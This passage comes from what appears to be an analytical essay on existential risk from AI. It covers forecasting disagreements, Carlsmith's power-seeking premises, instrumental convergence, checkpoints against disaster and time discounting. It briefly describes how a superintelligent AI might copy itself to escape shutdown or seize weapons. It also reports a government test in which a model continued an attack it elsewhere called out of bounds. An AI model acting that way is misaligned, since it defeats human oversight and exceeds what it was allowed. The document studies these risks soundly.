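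It also assumes that the project takes equally long whenever it starts. If waiting five years taught researchers enough to finish a ten-year project in five, they would finish on the same date. If it only cut the project to seven years, they would finish two years late, which at 3 percent a year adds about 4 percentage points to the risk. In this model, waiting adds no risk only if each year of waiting shortens the project by at least a year.

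Real preparation is also rarely all or nothing. A half-finished test for dangerous abilities might still catch something, and a finished one might fail. The model includes only the chance of being unprepared. It leaves out how bad the harm would be, what else people could do with the five years, and whether a later harm should count for less. Nobody knows L, because estimates of when AI will arrive are easy to find but hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long it would take to make it safe.

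### Will there be a clear signal?

If AI has the same chance of arriving every year, people get no warning that it is close, which makes waiting much less safe. One of the first comments below Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on this question explains why with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 more rolls, and should still expect 20 more just before rolling the 1. Similarly, a forecaster who correctly gives AI a 5 percent chance of arriving each year will say that it is 20 years away on average, and will still say so the year before it arrives.

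Hanson doesn't expect AI to arrive suddenly, because he argues that most innovation consists of many small steps. In a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, for example, he found some jumps in performance, but each was a small part of the total improvement. If AI also improves in small steps, he expects people to see concrete signs of trouble before it is too late.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that seeing signs won't be enough to make people act. ("Artificial general intelligence" usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people can.) He starts with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students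 reacted 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they stay calm and watch the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks no AI achievement will ever serve as such an alarm, because people will always be able to explain it away.

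He adds that even experts often don't know how close a breakthrough is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but the two of them flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he was running one three years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

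These examples show that an expert's confident "not soon" can be badly wrong, but not how often, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which the breakthrough came early. He acknowledges that plenty of people who said "fifty years" were right.

Katja Grace, who led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, disputes his account of how people respond to danger. She points to a filmed version of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing (Grace, 2021). She thinks people usually become concerned gradually, and that fear of embarrassment slows them down without stopping them from acting. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another goes to look, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking up early. Some scientists, for example, worried about the ozone layer before 1976, when a report by the US National Academy of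 Sciences strongly supported them. Several countries later banned the chemicals responsible.

Events since then support each of them in part. Yudkowsky expected that even after a flood of frightening results, sceptics would concede only that AGI was "only 15 years away now, maybe, possibly". Respected people now openly give much shorter forecasts, so the embarrassment has faded more than he expected. Some have changed their minds very quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts how Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

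But Yudkowsky seems to have been right that people would keep arguing about the signs. An essay for the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes how its author saw ChatGPT's release in 2022 as an early sign of a tsunami, when dismissing language models was still the norm. Experts also disagreed about what the hacking incidents of 2026 meant. Most people now agree that AI is important but disagree about what to do.

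Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Someone who would be embarrassed to leave a smoky room can say beforehand, "if the alarm goes off, I'll go outside". The capability thresholds in AI companies' policies work similarly. OpenAI, for instance, defined its Critical level for hacking the year before it had to decide whether Astra had reached it. Agreeing on that definition would probably have been harder in the middle of the scare. But such a threshold binds only the company that set it, and the company can change it.

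### Checkpoints on the way to disaster

Some people think a warning is less important because humanity will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this argument briefly when he writes that the way to deal with the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one".

Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligent AI to want to keep us alive, because AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres. It could do without us only if machines ran the whole economy, from mining to chip factories, and getting there would take a long time and many decisions. An AI could also kill large numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build them. At each of these steps, people could notice the danger and intervene.

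In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument that people can prevent the disaster because a threatening superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints and people can intervene at each one. They then separate the checkpoints that come before anyone builds a superintelligence from those that come after.

Swoboda and colleagues find the later ones unconvincing. A superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, so it might take control of weapons that nobody had given it. It could copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. It might also be so involved in running power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, once asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" Swoboda and colleagues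 think he underestimated the problem, and note that he has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

This criticism depends heavily on the word "superintelligence". A system excellent at hacking but poor at most other things would still need people to keep its computers running, and checkpoints of this kind might well stop it. In the worst of the UK government's test cases in 2026, a human reviewer rejected the malicious code. But nobody had given the agents permission to attack anyone, so it would be a mistake to count only the powers that people deliberately give AI systems.

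Swoboda and colleagues find the earlier checkpoint, whether to build a superintelligence at all, more promising. But it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree to stop. Models have developed abilities that their makers didn't predict, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risk. When the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause in 2023, none of the leading ones did. That is fair evidence about a voluntary pause when the danger seemed remote to many people, but weaker evidence about what governments would do after a serious disaster.

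Pinker has also argued that the safety culture of advanced societies will take care of the risks of AI. Russell replies that a safety culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out what could go wrong and finding ways to prevent it. Checkpoints require the same work, since someone has to design the test that shows a model is dangerous, give an official the power to stop it, and make sure the off switch works.

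Waiting for a checkpoint therefore makes sense only if enough time will remain after people reach it. A ten-year project can wait for the alarming step if that step comes 20 years before the danger, but if it comes only two years before, people must already have done eight years of the work. Even advocates of waiting accept some work in the meantime. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction risk to continue, as long as it isn't a global priority, and Hanson doesn't mind small groups studying unlikely scenarios on small budgets.

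## How much weight can a probability bear when nobody can measure it?

An insurer can estimate the chance that a 19-year-old will crash a car this year, because millions of 19-year-olds have driven and some have crashed. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a city, but they can estimate the chance by counting asteroids and calculating their orbits. Neither method works for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory predicts how systems far more capable than people would behave. So when Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, he is reporting how strongly he believes it.

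Philosophers call this a subjective probability, or credence. Someone with a credence of 5 percent would find the event about as surprising as drawing a black ball from a bag of 5 black balls and 95 white. A forecaster who gives hundreds of credences about elections and oil prices soon has a record that anyone can check. Forecasts of extinction are much harder to check. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites slow feedback and the lack of good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes.

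Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by then, another gives 0.12 percent, and you think each is equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happens, the odds in favor of the second forecaster rise by a factor of 0.9988 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.25, so your confidence in that forecaster should rise from 50 percent to about 56 percent.

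People's estimates of the risk of human extinction depend heavily on the format in which they give them. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5 percent. When people answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

### Carlsmith's six premises

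Splitting such a judgement into parts can make it easier to inspect. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) did this for the danger that AI systems take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith was at the time at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk.

His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He breaks the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

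Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. The table shows their median answers from May 2023, as reported in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
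| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
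| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure but no calculation. He puts the third premise at only 40 percent partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems before anyone deploys a system, and because companies will face lawsuits and regulation if they deploy a faulty one. On the fourth, he expects smaller accidents to give warning first, but he doubts that countries will cooperate or that less responsible companies will hold back. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars is roughly the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the loss of all human power.

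He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, without changing the six figures for the premises. That was at least double the 5 percent he had given about a year earlier, which people still quote.

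### Does splitting the question help?

Some critics think this method makes catastrophe look too likely, because small overestimates at each step multiply. Suppose each of six premises has a 50 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are, so the chance of all six is 1.6 percent. Someone who puts each premise at 60 percent gets 4.7 percent, about three times the correct figure, although none of the six estimates looks unreasonable. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt. The scenario strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of this type usually turn out wrong. He adds that he mostly discusses AI risk with friends and colleagues, most of whom already worry about it.

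Others think the method makes catastrophe look too unlikely. People are reluctant to call any claim nearly certain, so every extra premise lowers the product. If someone never goes above 90 percent, six premises give at most 53 percent and twelve give at most 28 percent, even if both lists describe the same event. When people estimate the later premises, they also find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the usual safeguards have failed badly, which ought to raise the chance that they will fail again.

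Nate Soares calls the 5 percent figure "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* criticizes the argument for listing the conditions for catastrophe when it could have listed the conditions for safety. This choice can change the estimate a lot. If safety required six separate successes, each with an 80 percent chance, humanity would have only a 26 percent chance of reaching it.

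In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replies that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true at once. He also tried a version with three premises, which again gave about 5 percent. That is weak evidence against the objection, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six and deliberately kept his answers consistent. The superforecasters' answers provide a better test. When asked directly for the chance that all six premises are true, they said 1 percent, five times the product of their separate answers, which is roughly what we would expect if the second objection is right. But some of the gap may come from the arithmetic, because multiplying a group's median answers doesn't generally give the median of its members' products.

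Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger, so the final product deserves little trust. Splitting the estimate into premises is more useful for finding out where people disagree. The first four premises multiply to about 13.5 percent on Carlsmith's figures and about 10 percent on the superforecasters', so they roughly agree on the chance that power-seeking AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Many people would find either figure shocking. They disagree almost entirely about what happens next. The superforecasters expect people to regain control, and they are much less sure that losing control for good would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that second point as largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record is little help.

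### Would capable systems seek power?

The third and fourth premises rely on an idea called instrumental convergence. An agent can usually get more of what it wants, whatever that is, if it has more money and more computers and nobody can switch it off. Agents with very different goals might therefore all seek power.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for most goals but denies that this shows much about what agents will do. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit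 and examines two arguments for it.

The first argument is that developers can't specify goals precisely. Stuart Russell imagines a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. Thorstad expects AI systems to have slightly wrong goals, but he argues that the known examples fall far short of supporting the argument, and many involve very simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests.

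The second argument is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and stay in whichever of three places it likes best. If someone assigns values to these four outcomes at random, the best one will be in the room three times out of four. In this sense, most possible sets of values favour staying switched on.

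Thorstad replies by replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room still has three, the best outcome will be in Dreamland 100 times out of 103. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to lock themselves away, and the danger would have an easy solution. If that conclusion is absurd, we can't predict how a real agent will behave by counting possible sets of values, since developers don't choose an AI's values at random.

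This is a strong objection to the view that mathematics alone shows that AI will seek power. It is less damaging to Carlsmith's argument, whose fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power. If companies deployed 1,000 different systems and each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of having dangerous enough goals, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. But a single bad system among 999 decent ones might be easier to stop than many, so defending the fourth premise this way makes the fifth less likely.

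Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o also looks weaker after the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5. In those tests, the model continued an attack that it usually called out of bounds when asked about it separately. A model's ability to give the right moral answer is therefore poor evidence that it will act on that answer. The tests don't prove that models seek power, since Mythos 5 seems to have continued the attack only to finish its exercise.

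In *ASI existential risk* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Nielsen (2025) thinks too much of the debate is about rogue machines. He thinks the danger comes from the power such systems would provide, regardless of who uses it. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s and made chemical weapons, but lacked the competence to carry out its plans. A future cult with a superintelligent adviser might have that competence. This danger would remain even if the power-seeking premises were completely refuted, and it would add to Carlsmith's 5 percent, which excludes catastrophes that people cause by using AI.

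### Twenty-two forecasters

If the arguments were clear enough, people who studied them together for long enough should come to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical". The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI risk or related subjects. The concerned participants were all experts. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

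For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. "Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

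According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent among the concerned between the start and the end, and rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent among the sceptics. The discussion wasn't the only reason for the small fall among the concerned. Three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed this to the greater attention that politicians and the public were giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

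Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain their disagreement. They also agreed about much of the future. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

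This difference in timing helps explain why the groups' estimates were much closer for a longer period. The concerned gave a median of 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent when asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years. The disasters included extinction, loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. Because the institute changed both the period and the list of outcomes, the results don't show how much each change narrowed the gap. They do show that many sceptics expected serious trouble from AI, but not in this century.

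The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues trace much of the rest to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned started from the fact that the arrival of humans has often driven less intelligent species to extinction.

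The study can't show how many experts hold each view, because the institute chose people who disagreed. But the institute had seen the same resistance to persuasion in an earlier, larger tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views.

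Nielsen compares the disagreement about superintelligence to one in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions would warm the planet, because they trusted different simple models. Scientists needed decades of better models and measurements to agree. Nielsen thinks research on superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models, and that experts disagree mainly about how much such models should convince anyone. He thinks AI presents a further difficulty, because nobody can predict in detail what a system much more intelligent than people would do.

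### What the money has to achieve

Someone deciding how to spend money can't wait for the experts to agree. The usual tool for such decisions is expected value, found by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose a charity has a sum of money that would certainly save 1,000 lives if spent on present harms. It could instead spend the money on preventing a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The second choice saves as many lives on average if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by

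1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8 million.

This comparison counts only people now alive. It is also simpler than most real ones, because a project that prevents wrongful arrests may do a lot of good without saving a life, and someone would have to decide how many wrongful arrests are as bad as one death.

The size of the risk, which is the subject of most of the public argument, doesn't appear in this calculation. It only limits how much risk the money could remove. If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 percent, the charity breaks even by removing about one part in 9,600 of it. If someone more worried puts it at 20 percent, the charity has to remove one part in 1.6 million. The sceptic could still favour the spending if the project looked very promising, and the worried person could oppose it if they thought the project would achieve nothing.

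The reduction in risk is hard to estimate. Suppose that $10 billion of safety research would lower the risk by one percentage point, and that the charity has $5 million. Its share of the reduction would be 1 in 200,000, which would save an average of 40,000 lives, or 40 times the break-even figure. But this result depends on the assumed percentage point, which nobody has measured. If the research lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a point, the same $5 million would save an average of 400 lives, and the charity would do better to spend it on present harms.

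The spending might even increase the risk. Nielsen gives the example of a method, developed by researchers concerned about safety, that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, and that success helped start the race towards superintelligence. Nielsen fears that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction more likely, although he hopes he is wrong.

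Even a small doubt about whether a grant lowers or raises the risk can reverse the answer. Suppose a grant has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by 1 in 5 million, which is enough that the charity should fund it. If the chances are 55 and 45 percent, the average reduction is only 1 in 10 million, and the charity should save the 1,000 people instead. Hardly anyone could know the effects of a research grant precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

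### Pascal's mugging

Some people distrust the whole calculation because it seems to let anyone justify anything by naming a large enough disaster. Nick Bostrom's 2009 paper "Pascal's Mugging" illustrates this worry with a story. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the man has magical powers and will keep his word, the mugger can promise ten quadrillion times the value of the wallet. The expected value of handing it over is then ten wallets. Unless Pascal's doubts grow as fast as the promises, the mugger can always make an offer large enough to justify handing over the wallet.

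Philosophers call the view that Pascal should pay "fanaticism". More exactly, fanaticism holds that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however small, there is some prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the certain benefit.

In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Bradley Monton argued that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, and he set his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Others have proposed far higher thresholds. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such a man gives that possibility no thought.

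Hayden Wilkinson, however, defended fanaticism in a 2022 paper. One of his arguments proceeds in small steps. Most people would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99 percent chance of saving a thousand. They would probably also accept a slightly smaller chance of saving a million, and so on. If each step lowers the probability by 1 percent of its current value and saves enough additional lives to make the trade worthwhile, about 1,600 steps lead from certainty to a chance of 1 in 8 million, and further steps can make the chance as small as anyone likes. Someone who rejects the final gamble must either refuse one of these trades, which all look reasonable, or deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall.

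People who put the risk from AI at 10 percent don't need to take a side in this dispute. They believe the disaster is about as likely as a coin landing heads three times in a row, and nobody needs a special theory of tiny probabilities to care about that. The same is true of the median sceptic in the 2023 study, whose estimate of 0.12 percent, or about 1 in 830, is well above even Buffon's threshold. The dispute matters for someone who thinks the total risk is 1 in a trillion but wants to spend heavily on reducing it because so much is at stake.

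The charity's own effect on the risk may still be only 1 in 8 million, which Buffon would have ignored. But if 80,000 such grants together lowered the risk by one percentage point, and every donor ignored their own share, they would together give up a reduction that each of them considers well worth having. Voters face the same problem, since one vote almost never decides a national election. It therefore makes more sense to apply any threshold to the combined effect of everyone's efforts, though this still requires a good reason to think that effect is large.

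### Can such numbers guide policy?

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They said that AI forecasters have only their judgement, and that nobody can tell whether a forecaster is good at predicting events that have never happened. They also argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that one expert's hunch that the risk is 10 percent isn't such a reason. They preferred policies that would help whether the risk was large or negligible.

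People who won't state a probability are still guessing at one, and stating it at least lets opponents dispute the guess. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that people at congressional hearings on AI already assume the risks are large enough to matter, but hardly any of them state the probability they start from.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that people don't need a precise estimate to take a risk seriously. He relies on the risk-management rule that he and Connelly had cited against *Nature*'s editorial, under which even an improbable disaster deserves attention if it would be bad enough. He compares AI with the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather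 could make their rubber seals fail. NASA officials were appalled at the proposed delay, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

NASA's engineers also had no large set of trials to draw on. Its managers were aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but when the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed the engineers afterwards, they put it at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights is only a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from something that could kill everybody.

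Price concludes that the burden of proof is uneven. Someone who wants to keep AI risk on the agenda need only show that it isn't extremely improbable, while someone who wants to dismiss it must be almost certain. Hospitals accept the same imbalance when they treat many patients with chest pain as possible heart attack cases, knowing that most of them will be fine. Price answers the Pascal's mugging objection by noting that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". He adds that it matters who is giving the warning, since many of the people who warn about AI helped to build it, while the mugger has no expertise in magic.

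This is convincing as an argument for scrutiny, which is a small burden compared with what is at stake. It can't justify every policy, because some precautions also lead to deaths. Suppose a long pause in AI development would delay new medical treatments, causing a million deaths. The pause would then have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000 to prevent as many expected deaths as it caused. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent would need to believe that the pause removes 1/1,600 of it, while a sceptic who puts it at 0.12 percent would need to believe that the pause removes about a tenth.

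One of the sceptical forecasters in the 2023 study said that a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response, because both are far too high. That is reasonable for measures that sacrifice little, such as testing models before release and keeping dangerous ones away from the internet. But the imagined pause would sacrifice much more, so whether it saves lives could depend on which estimate is correct, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can yet say which is better.

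## Does a harm count for less because it comes later?

The charity's break-even calculation treated a death in fifty years as just as bad as a death tomorrow. The last part of the argument from distance implies that this is a mistake. On this view, a far-off danger matters less than a near one, even if people could prevent either today.

Economists use a discount rate to express how much less a harm or benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At a yearly rate of r, a harm t years away has 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t of the weight it would have today.

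| Years until the harm | Weight left at 1 percent | Weight left at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.1% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 60.8% | 22.8% |
| 100 | 37.0% | 5.2% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.00004% |

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, preventing one death this year counts as much as preventing 19 deaths a century from now. Over three years, discounting makes little difference.

People discount later harms for different reasons. Some simply prefer the present. Others expect later generations to be richer and so better able to bear a loss, or think the harm may never happen.

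### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually calculate the rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician whose 1928 paper on saving inspired it:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the discount rate on consumption, meaning the goods and services people use.
- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, or how much less well-being itself counts for each year of delay.
- η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.
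- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a thought experiment for estimating η. Imagine taking money from someone who has £50,000 and carrying it in a leaky bucket to someone who has £20,000. If you think the transfer is worth making even if up to 60 percent leaks away, your η is 1. If your limit is 40 percent, your η is about 0.55.

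HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the British government's discount rate at 3.5 percent for projects of up to 30 years. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, divides this into 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 2 percent for growth (an η of 1 times a g of 2 percent), and 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe. Ramsey's formula does not include the catastrophe component.

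Small differences in the discount rate can change which policy people favor. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about how much to spend on slowing climate change, and Greaves attributes this almost entirely to their discount rates, which were 1.4 percent for Stern and 5 percent for Nordhaus. A loss of $1 million in a hundred years is worth about $250,000 today at Stern's rate and about $7,600 at Nordhaus's.

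### Will later people be richer?

The growth term makes sense for financial losses. If consumption grows at 2 percent a year, it doubles in 35 years, and with an η of 1, losing £1,000 will then hurt people half as much as it does now. An AI system that emptied bank accounts in 2061 would therefore do less harm per pound than one that did so today.

Discounting later harms because people will be richer makes much less sense for deaths. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, points out that a death takes all future consumption from one person, rather than a little from everyone in a wealthy population. People also give up more to avoid an early death as they get richer, and doubling parents' income doesn't halve their grief for a child.

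British practice already allows for this. The government discounts health at 1.5 percent because it considers the growth term irrelevant to health. Freeman and Groom would prefer one rate for everything, with the money value of health raised each year. They note that if this value rises by 2 percent a year, the results will be much the same.

A catastrophe could also reverse economic growth and leave later people much poorer than people are now, which would make help worth more to them. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend a discount rate of 1.5 percent, half their standard rate, for projects that pay off mainly in a disaster. Their examples include preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks, but the same reasoning would apply to protection against an AI catastrophe.

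### Might the harm never happen?

An expected value calculation already allows for the chance that a harm never happens. If someone estimates a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and then discounts the harm further because the future is uncertain, they count the same uncertainty twice. Tarsney finds the same mistake in one argument for discounting the harm from climate change.

Something else might also destroy humanity first, in which case the preparations would achieve nothing. Stern assumed a 0.1 percent chance of this each year, which leaves a harm a century away with about 90 percent of its weight. The Treasury's 1 percent would leave 37 percent, but it also covers smaller risks, such as a project becoming obsolete. If it covered only extinction, humanity would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a hundred years.

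Tarsney accepts this kind of discounting only for dangers that nobody can influence, such as a nearby exploding star, and these are extremely unlikely in any given year. It would be circular to count the risk from AI itself as a reason to spend less on reducing that risk.

### Is it reasonable to prefer the present?

Only pure time preference makes a later harm matter less in itself, and most philosophers who have written about it reject it. Henry Sidgwick held in the nineteenth century that, from an impartial point of view, when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey, quoted in Lloyd's *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021), called the preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". Greaves gives the example of curing a headache, which seems equally valuable in any year.

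Pure time preference also has strange results. If it applies to the past as well as the future, earlier deaths were worse than recent ones. At 1 percent a year, one death in 1526 was as bad as about 145 today. If it applies only to the future, people can predict that they will disagree with their own decisions. At 3 percent a year, a government should save one person this year instead of ten people a century from now. In 2126 neither date will be in the future, so the same rule will imply that the government should have saved the ten.

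Derek Parfit imagined a choice between preventing a minor catastrophe in 100 years and preventing a much greater one in 200 years, with the same cost and certain success either way. At an annual discount rate of 3 percent, the later catastrophe would have to be more than 19 times as large to deserve priority. Tarsney agrees with Parfit that there is no good reason to prevent the smaller one instead.

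Some economists reply that giving the future its full weight would demand too much of people now. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on certain plausible assumptions, people would have to save over two thirds of their income for later generations. Tarsney thinks this is a reason to limit the total sacrifice, not to give some recipients less weight. An American who gives only a modest amount to charity should prevent two cases of malaria in Ethiopia rather than one in Belize, even though Belize is nearer.

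The main defence of favouring the present relies on family ties. A father who cares more about his daughter than about a stranger doesn't think the stranger has a lower moral status. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, argues that people may likewise care most about the next generation, their children, and somewhat less about each generation after that.

Kinship justifies much less discounting than economists usually apply. It adds to the concern that people owe to everyone. That addition can fade to nothing over the generations, but a remote descendant still counts for at least as much as a stranger alive today. At a constant discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, one person today would count for as much as 1,710 people living 500 years from now. Mogensen thinks it would take excessive clan loyalty to value one of us above 1,710 living strangers. Kinship also gives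 no reason to help a present stranger before a future one. A Canadian donor is usually no more closely related to a man wrongly arrested in Kentucky than to someone born there in 2050.

Mogensen thinks the second limit largely disappears when humanity acts together. Suppose two mothers can rescue two of three drowning people, but only by working together. The three are the first mother's son, the second mother's daughter, and a stranger to both women. Neither mother has a special reason to save the other's child, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, everyone now alive may together have reason to favour the next generation over later ones. That could justify some discounting in a global treaty on AI.

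Lloyd goes further, arguing that nearness in time strengthens the duty to save people even without a family tie. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people Lloyd has asked would save the 5,000. But anyone with an annual discount rate above about 0.3 percent would make that choice. At 3 percent, it would still be right to save the 5,000 even if the later missile were going to kill 39,000.

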